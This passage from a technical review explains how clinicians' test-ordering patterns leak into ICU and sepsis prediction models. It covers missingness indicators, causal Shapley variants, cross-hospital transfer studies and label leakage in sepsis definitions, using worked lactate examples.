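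They then kept the coefficients of the physiological columns from the combined model and left out the indicators when making predictions. Among the models fitted in Boston and tested in Memphis, this version did best. It consistently beat the full combined model and often beat a model fitted without the indicators.

The fitted coefficients suggest why. Coefficients for the same feature had significantly opposite signs in different cohorts six times in the physiology-only models and twice in the combined models. The physiology-only model from Boston had an implausible curve for mean blood pressure, but in the combined model a lower pressure meant a higher risk, as doctors would expect. Filling gaps with normal values puts unmeasured patients at the same point on the curve as patients with truly normal readings. An indicator of whether the value was measured lets the model treat the two groups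 differently, so the unmeasured patients no longer distort the curve.

Evidence for this method is limited. The researchers added the analysis after seeing their other results. Dropping the indicators reduced accuracy in Boston itself, and the pattern was unclear for models fitted in Memphis, where the full combined models usually did best. The method also needs a model that adds up separate terms. In a neural network or a tree model, an indicator can change the effect of a test result, so there is no separate term to drop.

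#### Is the absorbed signal a mistake?

In the lactate example, the gap between high and normal results is 25 percentage points if the order is dropped after fitting, and 31.7 if the model is refitted without it. This does not necessarily mean that the smaller figure is the true effect of lactate and the rest is contamination.

Suppose another hospital tests all 1,000 of the same patients, and the 600 who went untested at the original hospital all have normal results. The death rate is then 40% for high results and 8.3% for normal ones, a gap of 31.7 points. The model that absorbed the ordering signal gets this gap exactly right. Patients who look ill still tend to have high lactate, so the result is a useful stand-in for what the doctor sees.

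If 60 of the 600 would have had high results, and six of those 60 died, the death rates are 29% and 8%, and both models overestimate the gap of about 21 points. Which model is closer to the truth therefore depends on the unmeasured lactate levels.

### Modelling the measurements themselves

Other methods give the model the timing of measurements as an input. *Recurrent Neural Networks for Multivariate Time Series with Missing Values* (Che, Purushotham and colleagues, 2018) introduced GRU-D, a neural network that processes a patient's record one time step at a time. At each step, the network receives the readings, a mask showing which variables staff measured, and the time since each variable's last measurement.

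Where a reading is missing, GRU-D uses a blend of the last reading and the average:

$$\hat{x}=\gamma\,x_{\text{last}}+(1-\gamma)\,\bar{x},\qquad \gamma=\exp\{-\max(0,\,w\delta+b)\}$$

Here δ is the time since the last reading, and the network learns *w* and *b* for each variable during fitting. The weight γ shrinks as the reading gets older. This assumes that the body tends to return to its usual state and that old readings matter less. The invented patient had a lactate of 4.0 mmol/L at one o'clock. If the average is 2.0 and γ has fallen to one half by four o'clock, the network uses 3.0. The network's internal memory of the patient fades in a similar way.

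GRU-D outperformed versions of the same network that filled gaps by ordinary methods, but it mixes the two signals more thoroughly than a table does. The filled-in lactate value of 3.0 depends on both the lactate result and how long ago someone drew the blood, so a SHAP value for lactate at four o'clock would include credit for both. Hiding the mask would not separate them, because the elapsed time also affects the filled-in values and the network's memory.

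Another type of model, a hidden Markov model, treats illness as a series of states that are not all observed directly. Sisk and colleagues describe one with four states, from stable to deteriorating, of which only the two end states are observed. Each state has its own rate of measurement, and each measurement temporarily makes another more likely. The model infers the state from the readings and their timing, assuming that closer monitoring means a less stable patient. A protocol that requires frequent readings in a stable patient would violate that assumption. The model also combines the two signals into one estimate of the patient's state.

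A joint model keeps them further apart. In the version that Sisk and colleagues set out, each patient has two hidden quantities. *U* is the patient's tendency to have high readings, and *V* is the tendency to have more measurements than the readings would predict. Leaving out the constant terms and known facts such as age, the model has three equations:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{reading}&=\alpha t+U\\ \text{chance of a measurement}&=h(\eta U+V+\kappa R_{\text{previous}})\\ \text{chance of the outcome}&=g(\beta_2U+\beta_3V)\end{aligned}$$

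The functions *g* and *h* each turn a sum into a probability, *t* is time, and *R* indicates whether staff took the previous scheduled measurement. The coefficient η accounts for measurements prompted by abnormal readings, β₂ describes how the readings relate to the outcome, and β₃ describes what the remaining pattern of measurement adds.

This joint model separates the two kinds of signal more explicitly than the methods so far, but it assumes that *U* and *V* are independent and that measurement and outcome are unrelated once both are known. *V* also combines everything the readings do not explain, including a nurse's well-founded worry, a ward rule and the number of staff on duty. Sisk and colleagues cite two comparisons in which joint models predicted little better than simple summaries. Joint models also take much more computing to fit, so the reason to use one is to separate the signals.

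### Shapley values that follow a causal diagram

Several versions of the Shapley value add assumptions about causes instead of changing the model or its columns, as the methods above do. Usually, illness produces signs that make a doctor suspicious, and the doctor orders a lactate test, which gives a result. Illness also raises the lactate in the blood, so it affects both whether there is a result and what its value is. The table has columns only for the order and the result, so only those two can share the credit.

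#### Causes before effects

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, dropped the requirement that two equally informative features get equal credit. Their method averages only over the orders in which known causes enter before their effects, rather than over every possible order. A modeller who knows only a few of the causal links can use just those. The method fills in absent features as conditional SHAP does.

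In the lactate example, the test order must enter the calculation before the result. For a tested patient, the order raises the average risk from 11.5% to 21.25%, so it gets +9.75 percentage points. A normal result then gets −6.25 points and a high one +18.75, as in the pattern-specific model. For an untested patient, the order gets −6.5 points and the result gets zero.

Frye and colleagues also describe the reverse choice, in which effects enter before their causes. It favours the most immediate cause of a prediction. The choice of direction changes the ranking, and so does the version of the Shapley value. All these figures are mean absolute values for the same model and patients:

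| Version | Order | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional SHAP | 0.048 | 0.045 |
| Conditional SHAP | 0.059 | 0.047 |
| Asymmetric, order enters first | 0.078 | 0.038 |
| Asymmetric, result enters first | 0.040 | 0.057 |
| Causal, order affects result | 0.063 | 0.041 |

Asymmetric Shapley values can give an upstream feature much more importance than ordinary ones do. In a model that predicted income from census data, Frye and colleagues found that a person's sex had a relatively small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one. Sex entered before marital status, occupation and working hours, which it helps to predict. A test order's value could rise in the same way because the order predicts many other columns.

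#### Setting a feature by force

The last row of the table uses the method from *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020). This method considers how the other features would change if someone set a feature to its value, whereas conditional SHAP uses the statistical association between the features. For example, setting the order to "yes" makes a high result possible, but setting the result does not change whether the doctor ordered the test.

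Heskes and colleagues object to asymmetric values in two situations. First, when two features share a cause but do not affect each other, asymmetric values still give credit to a feature the model ignores, because it is correlated with one the model uses. Second, adding a causal link of zero strength can change the values. In their example, a model returns 1 when exactly one of two yes/no inputs is "yes", and each input gets a quarter of a point when the output is 1. If the modeller declares that one input comes before the other, the earlier one gets zero and the later one gets half a point, although the data have not changed.

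Causal Shapley values avoid both problems, but the modeller has to decide why the features are correlated. If an order causes a result, the values in the example are 0.063 and 0.041. If the two are correlated only because illness causes both, setting one does not change the other, and the values match those of interventional SHAP, 0.048 and 0.045. Both explanations are partly true of a blood test. *shapr* (2025), a package for R and Python, can calculate asymmetric and causal values. The user must specify the causal order and, for causal values, which groups of features have a hidden common cause.

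#### Credit for links

*Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2020) assigns credit to the links in a causal diagram rather than to features. For example, a model might predict a 40% risk for a patient with a high lactate result and a 5% risk for an untested patient with normal blood lactate. Of the 35-point difference, 10 points pass along the direct link from the test order to the prediction. The other 25 require both a high blood lactate and an order that reveals it. Neither alone changes the result column, so Shapley Flow gives 12.5 points to each.

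The order's links therefore carry 22.5 points and the patient's actual blood lactate carries 12.5. The modeller could extend the diagram back to suspicion and illness. If illness were the only reason for an order, all 35 points would then flow from illness. If staffing or a ward rule also affected orders, part of the order's 22.5 points would flow from those factors instead.

Wang and colleagues tested their method on survey data from 9,932 people, with a model that predicts survival from 18 personal and laboratory measurements. They explained the difference between the model's predictions for a 35-year-old and a 40-year-old. Conditional SHAP gave the older person's age a value of −0.26, as if being older were protective. The person's magnesium level was typical of someone older than 40, so adding the true age lowered the predicted risk. Interventional SHAP gave age a value of +0.10, and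 the asymmetric method gave +0.16.

Shapley Flow needs the complete causal diagram and a formula for every link in it. Wang and colleagues called their own diagram an oversimplification. A hospital diagram would need a formula for how a clinician's suspicion leads to a test order, but the hospital's tables have no column for suspicion.

### Control analyses in a cancer study

Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues combined several of these safeguards in *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* (November 2026). They fitted a transformer, a neural network for sequences, to 2.78 million laboratory measurements from 3,905 patients with multiple myeloma or ovarian cancer, all treated at one hospital in Munich. The network predicts which of 162 complications will newly appear in a patient's record within two years.

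The researchers limited the process signal before fitting the transformer. They used only 39 routine tests, averaged repeat tests from the same day, and filled every gap with estimates from a separate network. They marked every value as present, so the transformer had no column showing which tests doctors had ordered, though it could still use the number and spacing of the days with tests. They also argue that doctors order most of these tests as part of a panel, so a sodium result doesn't mean anyone suspected a sodium problem.

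They then ran two controls. A model that used only the number of measurements and the time they covered had an average AUROC of 0.649, compared with 0.734 for the transformer. Shuffling which test occupied which input lowered the AUROC to 0.57, although the number of measurements stayed the same. They concluded that the predictions depend on the identity and values of the tests, not on ordering.

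The shuffling is good evidence that the transformer uses the values, because shuffling would have done little harm if the model had relied mainly on the amount of testing. But the counts-only model reached 64% of the transformer's discrimination above 0.5, not far below the 75% that the counts recovered for deaths in MIMIC-IV. The controls therefore do not show that the amount of testing carries little information. To measure what the transformer would lose without the number and spacing of test days, the researchers would have to refit it without them.

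Another result supports their view. Refitting the transformer without the imputation step, which should leave the gaps visible, changed its median AUROC by only 0.001 on patients from the same hospital, so knowing which tests were missing seems to have added almost nothing for these patients.

A test shortly before a diagnosis may be part of the investigation that led to it. To check this, the researchers excluded complications recorded within 90 days of the last test in the input. The AUROC for death barely changed, from 0.697 to 0.696, while for bacterial infections it fell by 0.062. This check removes the effect of tests that doctors ordered because they were close to a diagnosis, but not the effect of extra testing in a patient who has been ill for months.

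The study also shows why blanking out a column can mislead. Hiding age from the fitted transformer hurt its predictions of cardiovascular disease more than hiding any other single input, but refitting it without age changed its overall accuracy by only 0.004. Two of the 39 inputs are estimates of kidney function that laboratories calculate from creatinine and age, so a refitted network can recover age from them. In a registry that lacked both estimates, leaving out age lowered the AUROC by 0.024. Information about whether a test was ordered can likewise remain in the result columns after the order column is removed.

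### What the records cannot settle

Causal Shapley values can divide an outcome, such as a patient's risk of death, among the features, as well as a model's prediction. Researchers call these do-Shapley values, after the notation for setting a variable by intervention. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) proves that they are identifiable, meaning that the data and a causal diagram allow only one answer, if and only if the effect of setting each feature on its own is identifiable.

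A test order is likely to fail this condition. To find the effect of ordering a lactate test, a modeller would need to compare patients who differ only in whether the test was ordered, but doctors order it for patients who look ill. If the record does not contain what the doctor saw, the modeller cannot separate the effect of the order from the effect of the illness.

A further problem is that *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) assumes that every combination of feature values can occur, but a test cannot have a result without an order.

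Two very different hospitals could produce the same lactate table, with the same 1,000 rows and death rates of 5%, 15% and 40%. At the first, doctors order lactate for patients with cold, mottled skin, which suggests poor circulation but which nobody enters in the record. At the second, a rule requires the test for everyone admitted at night, and these patients die more often because fewer staff are on duty. The coefficient of 0.10 for the order then reflects physiology at the first hospital and staffing at the second. Every method above that uses only these rows produces the same result for both.

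New information could separate the two kinds of signal. Staff could record why they ordered each test, or the hospital could test every patient for a few months. Researchers could also look for something that changes how often doctors order a test but has no other link to the outcome, such as a change in the blood-collection schedule. Without such information, a modeller who deletes the test-order column to keep only the physiology may remove the only data that reflects the condition of the patient's skin.

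## Do ordering patterns still predict in another hospital or under new habits?

Suppose the ICU in the lactate example starts testing every patient on admission. The 600 patients who would have gone untested all have normal results, and the same 115 patients die. The model adds 10 percentage points of risk for an order, so the 600 extra orders raise its predicted number of deaths by 60. Its average prediction is now 17.5%, while the true death rate is still 11.5%.

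A simple fix is to keep the formula but set the order column to its old average of 0.4 for everyone, much as the researchers who predicted vasopressor use ignored the measurement indicators after fitting. The average prediction then stays at 11.5%:

| Group | Patients | Prediction using the order column | Prediction with the column fixed at 0.4 | Actual death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal result | 900 | 15% | 9% | 8.3% |
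| High result | 100 | 40% | 34% | 40% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 17.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% |

The fixed version is right on average but underestimates the risk of patients with a high result by 6 percentage points. Its log loss is 0.326, compared with 0.344 for the original model and 0.357 for a model that gives everyone the same risk. The original model's log loss was 0.313 before the new rule, so the rule has erased about 70% of its advantage over the same-risk model.

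Both versions have an AUROC of 0.640, down from 0.728 before the rule, because both rank every high result above every normal one. A hospital that checked only AUROC would notice the drop but miss the 60 excess predicted deaths.

SHAP could make the order column look more important after the rule. If the reference patients still date from before the rule, every patient gets +0.06 for the order, so the column's mean absolute SHAP value rises from 0.048 to 0.060, although the column can no longer distinguish between patients.

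Fixing the column works this well only because all the extra results were normal. If 60 of the 600 extra results were high, the original model would predict 19% on average and the fixed version 13%. If a shortage of test kits stopped all lactate testing, the original model would predict 5% for everyone. The fixed version would predict 9%, which is still too low, because the table stores a missing result as a normal one.

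### A model can change the habits it learned from

Groenwold (2020), in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems*, described how a model could change the ordering habits it relies on. For example, a family doctor may skip a cholesterol test because the patient seems at low risk, so a missing result predicts good health. Once doctors learn that the model uses the test, they may order it for different patients, which would change what a missing result means. Groenwold calls this the "curse of knowing".

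Groenwold illustrated the problem with 20,000 simulated people. Each had one measurable risk factor and one that never appeared in the record, such as a doctor's impression of the patient. Both raised the risk of the outcome, which about 34% of people had. Both also made a measurement more likely, so the measurable factor was missing for about 95% of people at the lowest risk and fewer than 1% of those at the highest. A logistic regression used the measured value, with a zero where it was missing, and a missingness indicator. Groenwold then applied the fitted model to 20,000 new people under four patterns of measurement:

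| Who has a measurement in the new data | Average prediction minus true risk (percentage points) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The same kinds of people as before | −0.4 | 0.699 |
| Everyone | +10.4 | 0.663 |
| A random half | −2.4 | 0.541 |
| Nobody | −15.1 | 0.500 |

While habits stayed the same, the model beat one that had complete data on the measurable factor, which reached only 0.663, because the indicator carried some information about the hidden factor. When everyone had a measurement, the predictions were too high, as in the lactate example. Apart from when no one was measured, the model ranked people worst when a random half were measured, because it gave a low risk to everyone without a measurement and they were now no healthier than the rest.

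Leaving out the indicator did not solve the problem. Groenwold also fitted a model only to people who had a measurement, and its predictions were too high by the same 10.4 points when everyone was measured, because it estimated risk among people whom doctors chose to test. Likewise, a lactate model fitted only to the 400 tested patients would predict 15% after a normal result, although the rate under universal testing is 8.3%.

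Groenwold's numbers come from one set of simulated data, and the size of the error depends on how strongly the hidden factor affects both testing and the outcome. The simulation shows that the mechanism works but doesn't measure how often doctors behave this way. Groenwold expects the problem to be smaller when software runs the model in the background, because doctors may not know its inputs, and larger when they use a score chart that lists those inputs. A published SHAP ranking would also show doctors which tests a model depends on.

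### The same hospital in later years

Testing habits and record systems also change for reasons unrelated to any model. The public version of MIMIC-III hides the real dates of care, so most researchers who used it mixed patients from all years. Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, obtained the year of each admission under a special agreement. Using 21,877 ICU stays, they trained models on earlier years to predict death in the ICU from the first 24 hours of data, then tested them on later years.

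Each of 181 laboratory tests and vital signs had three inputs per hour: the value, a flag for whether staff had measured it in that hour, and the time since the last measurement. In 2008 the hospital replaced its record system, CareVue, with MetaVision, which changed the item number for heart rate from 211 to 220045. For a model trained on the old system, the heart rate column was then blank for every new patient, even though nurses were still measuring it.

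After the change, the AUROC for predicting death fell by up to 0.29, with the largest fall in a random forest. Most models did not recover quickly, even when Nestor and colleagues retrained them each year on all the earlier data. The exception was GRU-D, a network that uses the time since each measurement, which began to recover after about two years of new data. When they grouped the 181 items into 68 clinical categories, so that both heart rate codes went into one column, the AUROC fell by at most 0.06.

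The 0.29 drop reflects the loss of the test results as well as the pattern of testing, so it doesn't measure how badly ordering patterns alone transfer. It does show that a model cannot distinguish a software change from a change in care if both leave the same values missing. Part of the remaining 0.06 drop may come from real changes in practice. For instance, one blood pressure item began to appear much more often in 2004, although the record system was the same.

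Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, studied a period without a change of system. They trained neural networks on MIMIC-IV patients from 2008 to 2010 and tested them on patients up to 2019. Many inputs were yes/no columns for whether a patient had a given test, drug or procedure. The AUROC for sepsis had fallen by 0.090 by 2017–2019, which means missing about one more case in a group of 100 patients, 11 of whom develop sepsis.

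The drift was larger for sepsis and for long ICU stays than for death or the start of mechanical ventilation. Length of stay depends on discharge decisions, and researchers usually identify sepsis partly from orders for antibiotics and cultures. A change in clinicians' habits can therefore alter these outcomes as well as the model's inputs. The study does not separate the effects of changed outcomes from those of changed inputs.

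### From one hospital to 204

These studies compare whole models, so they cannot show whether ordering patterns transfer worse than test results. Benjamin Pike tested this directly in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*. The models predicted death in hospital for patients still in the ICU after 48 hours, using measurements from those 48 hours. Pike built the inputs in nested sets, each of which kept everything from the one before:

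- **Latest values:** 42 columns, mostly the most recent reading of each measurement, plus basic facts, urine output and ventilation.
- **Trajectories:** 326 columns, which add how severe, variable and rising or falling the readings were.
- **Observation patterns:** 510 columns, which add how often and when staff took the readings.

A smaller baseline had 10 columns, and the largest set, with 915, gave little extra benefit within the Boston hospital.

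The training data were 7,762 patients whom the Boston hospital recorded in MetaVision before 2013. Pike tested the models on 21,682 later patients from the same hospital, in MIMIC-IV, and on 43,878 patients from 204 hospitals in eICU. For eICU, Pike matched the variables and units by hand and removed the columns with no equivalent, mainly those that depend on ventilation. The results are averages over 20 fits of each model:

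| Inputs | MIMIC-IV log loss | MIMIC-IV AUROC | eICU log loss | eICU AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest values | 0.2979 | 0.849 | 0.3087 | 0.790 |
| Plus trajectories | 0.2843 | 0.870 | 0.2943 | 0.819 |
| Plus observation patterns | 0.2787 | 0.876 | 0.2953 | 0.818 |

Trajectories cut log loss by similar amounts in both datasets, 0.0136 in MIMIC-IV and 0.0145 in eICU. Observation patterns cut it by a further 0.0056 in MIMIC-IV (95% interval 0.0042 to 0.0071). In eICU they raised it by 0.0011, but the interval ran from a fall of 0.0009 to a rise of 0.0036, so they may have made no difference.

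The eICU average gives more weight to hospitals with more patients. When Pike counted every hospital equally, observation patterns raised log loss by 0.0034, and the interval excluded zero. They helped in 57% of the 79 larger hospitals but in 48% of all hospitals, about what chance would give. Pike also refitted the models on 30 resampled versions of the Boston data. Trajectories improved the predictions for eICU in all 30, while observation patterns improved them in 11.

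The comparison probably understates how much the models use ordering, because the trajectory columns for severity and variability already contain some of that information. The 0.0056 is only what the explicit ordering columns add beyond it.

### From many hospitals back to one

The result could mean that ordering patterns are useful only where a model learned them. Pike checked this by training on eICU instead. The table shows how much log loss changed when the models gained the observation patterns, so a negative number is an improvement:

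| Training data | Test data | Change in log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Boston, before 2013 | Boston, 2013 onwards | −0.0056 |
| Boston, before 2013 | eICU | +0.0011 |
| eICU | eICU hospitals left out of training | −0.0040 |
| eICU | Boston, before 2013 | −0.0054 |
| eICU | Boston, 2013 onwards | −0.0038 |
| eICU, 7,762 patients | Boston, before 2013 | −0.0084 |
| eICU, 7,762 patients | Boston, 2013 onwards | −0.0020 |

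Models trained on eICU benefited from observation patterns in hospitals they had never seen, including the one in Boston. They still did when Pike cut the training data to 7,762 patients, so the larger size of eICU does not explain the benefit. Adding the MIMIC-IV patients to the Boston training data did not produce a clear benefit in eICU either. Training on many hospitals seems to matter more than adding patients from a single one.

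A difference in scale does not seem to explain the failure in eICU. Heart rate readings are far denser there than in Boston, and a count has no unit that researchers can convert, so a model trained on about 30 readings a day could go wrong when patients have hundreds. But the mismatch should also cause trouble in the other direction, and the eICU models worked in Boston.

Pike suggests that training on varied measurement practices lets a model learn what ordering patterns mean in general. The lactate example shows how this could happen. Suppose researchers fit the model to 1,000 patients from the original hospital and 1,000 from the one that tests everyone. Of the 1,200 patients with a normal result, 120 (10%) die. The risk is still 5% for untested patients and 40% for those with high results, so the coefficient for the order falls from 0.10 to 0.05.

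At the hospital that tests everyone, the pooled model predicts 13% on average, closer to the true 11.5% than the original model's 17.5%. At the hospital that tests selectively, it predicts 10%, which is now too low. The pooled model makes a moderate error at both hospitals, whereas the original made a large one at the hospital that tests everyone.

Pike's results fit this pattern. In Boston from 2013 onwards, observation patterns improved predictions by 0.0056 when the model was trained on data from the same hospital, by 0.0038 when it was trained on the full eICU sample, and by 0.0020 when it was trained on a smaller eICU sample. Roughly a third to two-thirds of the benefit may therefore be common to many hospitals, with the rest local. But the estimates are noisy, as the smaller eICU sample gave a larger benefit than the full one for earlier Boston patients and a smaller benefit for later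 ones.

### Fewer measurements, or the same number at other times

A hospital may also keep its patients and reasons for testing but record fewer readings. Pike imitated this by randomly deleting measurements from the eICU records, recalculating every column and rerunning models trained on complete eICU records. Pike then tried two repairs. Recalibration shifts and stretches all the predictions with two numbers, without changing how the model uses its columns. Retraining fits the model again to records with the same share of measurements deleted. The table again gives the change in log loss from adding observation patterns:

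| Records in the test data | Model unchanged | Recalibrated | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | −0.0040 | | |
| Half of measurements kept | −0.0007 | −0.0023 | −0.0038 |
| A quarter kept | +0.0050 | −0.0002 | −0.0041 |
| Last 12 hours missing | +0.0180 | +0.0078 | |

Deleting measurements from the records removed the benefit of using observation patterns, and when only a quarter of the measurements remained, the patterns made predictions worse. Retraining the model on the sparser records restored the whole benefit. A patient with 12 blood tests keeps about three after the deletion, and the unchanged model treats that patient like someone whose doctors ordered only three. A retrained model can learn that three tests now mean what 12 used to mean.

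This recovery is weak evidence about what would happen under a rule like universal lactate testing. Random deletion shrinks the counts but leaves sicker patients with more measurements than others, so a retrained model can still use the difference. Under universal testing, the order column no longer distinguishes patients, and retraining can only remove its influence. Pike also notes that the deletions may not resemble real changes in monitoring, because staff decide whom to measure based on the patient's condition.

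Retraining also made the models with observation patterns worse on complete records, by 0.0035 after training on half of the measurements and by 0.0175 after training on a quarter. The second loss is larger than the entire gain from the trajectories in eICU. A model adapted to sparse records therefore has to change again if the hospital starts measuring more.

The timing of measurements affected the models' performance even when the number of measurements stayed the same. Pike kept about a quarter of each eICU patient's readings, chosen either at random or evenly spread over the 48 hours, and ran the models trained in Boston on them. With observation patterns, log loss was 0.043 lower for the evenly spread readings than for the random ones. With trajectories alone, the difference was 0.007. The 0.043 difference is nearly eight times the improvement from observation patterns in MIMIC-IV.

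In another test, Pike removed every reading from the last 12 hours, as a record system failure might, and compared this with removing the same number of readings at random. Losing the last 12 hours raised log loss by 0.032 when the inputs included observation patterns and by 0.007 with trajectories alone. The larger increase is probably because the timing columns make a long gap in readings look as if staff had no reason to check the patient. Both sets of inputs also lost the most recent test results, so the timing columns don't account for all of the increase.

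### Local habits or a common signal?

Pike cites two other studies from 2026 that also question the value of ordering patterns. Yamamoto, Wu and colleagues compared MIMIC-IV and eICU and found that models predicting death from sepsis transferred less well when they used these features (*Observation-process features are associated with larger domain shift in sepsis mortality prediction*). Zou, Wang and colleagues predicted acute kidney injury in the ICU and found that ordering patterns added little once a model had the trajectories (*From predictive signal to deployable value*).

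The second finding is more about the size of the benefit than whether it transfers. Doctors diagnose acute kidney injury from creatinine and urine output, so counts may add little to the trajectories of these two measurements. The sepsis finding is closer to Pike's but uses the same two databases, so it isn't independent evidence about other hospitals.

Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023), in *Generalisability of deep learning-based early warning in the intensive care unit*, give a reason to expect ordering patterns to predict less well at another hospital. A hospital's sepsis pathway may prescribe a fixed set of tests for suspected infection, and a model that learns to rely on those tests will do worse at a hospital with a different pathway. The researchers trained neural networks on MIMIC-IV, eICU, HiRID and a database from Amsterdam, 334,812 stays in all, and evaluated each network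 on the other databases. The largest drop in AUROC was 0.210, for acute kidney injury, when a network trained on the Amsterdam data was evaluated on eICU.

Rockenschaub and colleagues did not measure how much of that fall came from ordering patterns. They also found signs that varied training data help. A network trained on several databases did roughly as well on a new one as the best network trained on a single database, with exceptions for kidney injury. Networks trained on eICU or MIMIC-IV tended to transfer best, particularly to each other's databases. They suggest that with 208 hospitals in eICU, almost any test hospital resembles at least one in the training data.

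Neither Rockenschaub and colleagues nor Guo and colleagues found a consistent benefit from training methods designed to make a model learn only relationships that hold across hospitals or years. More recent data did help in Guo and colleagues' study, where training on 2008–2016 instead of 2008–2010 raised the AUROC in 2017–2019 by up to 0.049.

Ordering patterns can still help prediction in another hospital, as they did in Boston for models trained on eICU. But the evidence that varied training makes them safe to rely on is limited, coming mainly from one study of one outcome in American ICUs. Pike acknowledges that eICU and MIMIC differ in their patients and definitions as well as in the number of hospitals, so the variety of practices may not explain the result. None of these studies tested whether ordering patterns learned in the United States help in Europe.

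Varied training data also cannot prepare a model for a practice that none of the training hospitals follow. If every hospital in a database orders lactate selectively, a model trained on all of them will be wrong at a hospital that tests every patient.

A hospital with its own outcome data could measure how far to trust the ordering patterns. Pike combined the predictions of two Boston models, one with observation patterns and one without, and used 10,909 eICU patients to find the best weight for each. The weight on the model with observation patterns was 0.498 for complete records, 0.257 when half of the measurements remained and 0.091 when a quarter remained. The combination had a lower log loss than the model with observation patterns had after recalibration. But the eICU hospitals averaged only about 270 eligible patients each over two years, and Pike leaves open how well such adaptation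 works with so little local data.

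## Does the model know anything that clinicians do not already suspect?

An alert that depends on ordering patterns may add nothing to what the staff already think, even when those patterns predict well. For example, if a doctor suspects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to an infection, and orders a lactate test, the order itself could raise the patient's sepsis score and set off an alert. The alert would then warn the doctor about a condition they already suspected.

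Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) suggest in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* that a model that picks up clinicians' own prognoses could still help a hospital plan its beds and staffing. An early-warning system has to add to what staff already suspect, because its purpose is to change what they do next.

An informative order becomes label leakage when it is part of recognising the outcome that the model predicts. This happens more easily with some outcomes than others. A lactate order may indicate that a patient is likely to die, but it is not part of how death is determined. If the outcome is starting a drug that raises blood pressure, a doctor decides when it occurs, and the orders just before it may be steps towards that decision. The link is closer still for sepsis, because researchers use orders to define the outcome.

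### A diagnosis that depends on orders

No single test confirms sepsis, so researchers search the records for a combination of events. They usually use Sepsis-3, a 2016 consensus definition that requires a suspected infection and a rise of at least two points in the SOFA score. Databases don't record suspicion directly, so Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, inferred it from a culture of blood or another body fluid together with at least two doses of antibiotics, the first given between 72 hours before and 24 hours after the culture order. The SOFA rise had to fall between 48 hours before and 24 hours after the suspected infection. A model whose inputs include cultures and antibiotics therefore receives much of the information used to define its label.

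*The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (Lichtner, 2026) shows how closely a sepsis label can follow clinicians' treatment decisions. The study covers 40,132 ICU stays in Berlin. The database had no culture records, so the study defined suspected infection as antibiotics given at least once every 24 hours for at least three days. All 4,134 patients with sepsis met this condition by definition, but only 1,217 of the 35,998 others did. A single yes/no column for three days of antibiotics would flag 100% of the sepsis patients and leave 96.6% of the others unflagged. Its AUROC would be the average of those two percentages, about 0.98, without using any vital signs or test results. A column for any antibiotic use would reach 0.75.

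The three-day column is unsuitable for an early-warning model because it takes three days to fill. But shorter versions of it, such as a first dose or a culture order, are available within minutes and contain some of the same information.

The details of the label also vary between databases. Lichtner applied a neural network trained on MIMIC-IV, whose inputs included missingness indicators, to the Berlin patients, and its AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.67. The label may explain some of that drop, because 26% of the MIMIC-IV patients with sepsis did not have three days of antibiotics.

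A sepsis label that depends on treatment leaves out untreated patients, as Wong and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers who use it can measure whether a model flags sepsis before staff act, but not whether it finds cases that staff miss altogether.

### From the first signs to the label

In an invented example, a 62-year-old man is on a general ward. A model updates his sepsis score (0 to 100) throughout the day, and a score of 6 or more sets off an alert.

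| Time | Event | New inputs | Score | What an alert would add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 am | The routine round finds a fast pulse and a temperature of 38.4°C | Vital signs | 3 | A warning to everyone |
| 9 am | A worried nurse checks him again, off schedule | Extra readings | 4 | A warning to the doctor, but not the nurse |
| 10 am | The doctor orders lactate and a blood culture | Two orders | 9 | Little, since the doctor suspects sepsis |
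| 11 am | The lactate result is 2.6 mmol/L, and the doctor starts antibiotics | A result and a drug | 15 | Perhaps a sense of how severe it is |
| 3 pm | New blood tests raise his SOFA score by two points | The last part of the label | 30 | Nothing, because he now has sepsis by definition |

A model making a prediction at 10 am may use only what is already in the record, which includes the lactate order but not the result. Giving the model the day's average lactate, calculated at midnight, would break this rule.

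An early warning needs a stricter rule that allows only inputs that would exist even if nobody suspected anything. The 8 am vital signs qualify, as do the man's age, his medical history and any blood test the ward takes from everyone, but the 10 am orders do not. The lactate result is harder to classify because it describes his body but exists only because the doctor was suspicious. The nurse's extra readings are also borderline, since the doctor may not know about them.

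Researchers who test the model also have to decide which scores to count. One patient's highest score is 30 over the whole stay, 15 before the sepsis label, and 4 before the first order. With an alert threshold of 6, the model catches his sepsis if they count scores from the whole stay or only those before the label, but misses it if they count only scores before the first order.

Many clinicians would start treating sepsis well before the onset time used to label cases. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians at three medical centres read descriptions of eight real sepsis cases and, on average, recommended starting antibiotics 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. The real gap could be smaller, because people reading a short case description may suspect sepsis sooner than they would on a busy ward. But if it is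 close to seven hours, a model that predicts the label six hours ahead would alert staff after they had begun treatment.

### Counting only the predictions made before clinicians acted

Epic Systems, an electronic records company, released a sepsis model in 2018 that hundreds of American hospitals adopted. The model is a logistic regression whose inputs include antibiotics. When University of Michigan researchers tested it on their own hospital's patients in 2021, its AUROC was 0.63, which MedCity News (2021) misreported as the share of patients it classified correctly. The model set off alerts for nearly a fifth of all patients. According to MedCity, it identified sepsis in only 7% of the patients whose diagnosis a clinician had missed.

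Epic had claimed much better accuracy for its sepsis prediction tool, partly because it defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a researcher says Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied only on billing codes, which the researcher considers too imprecise.

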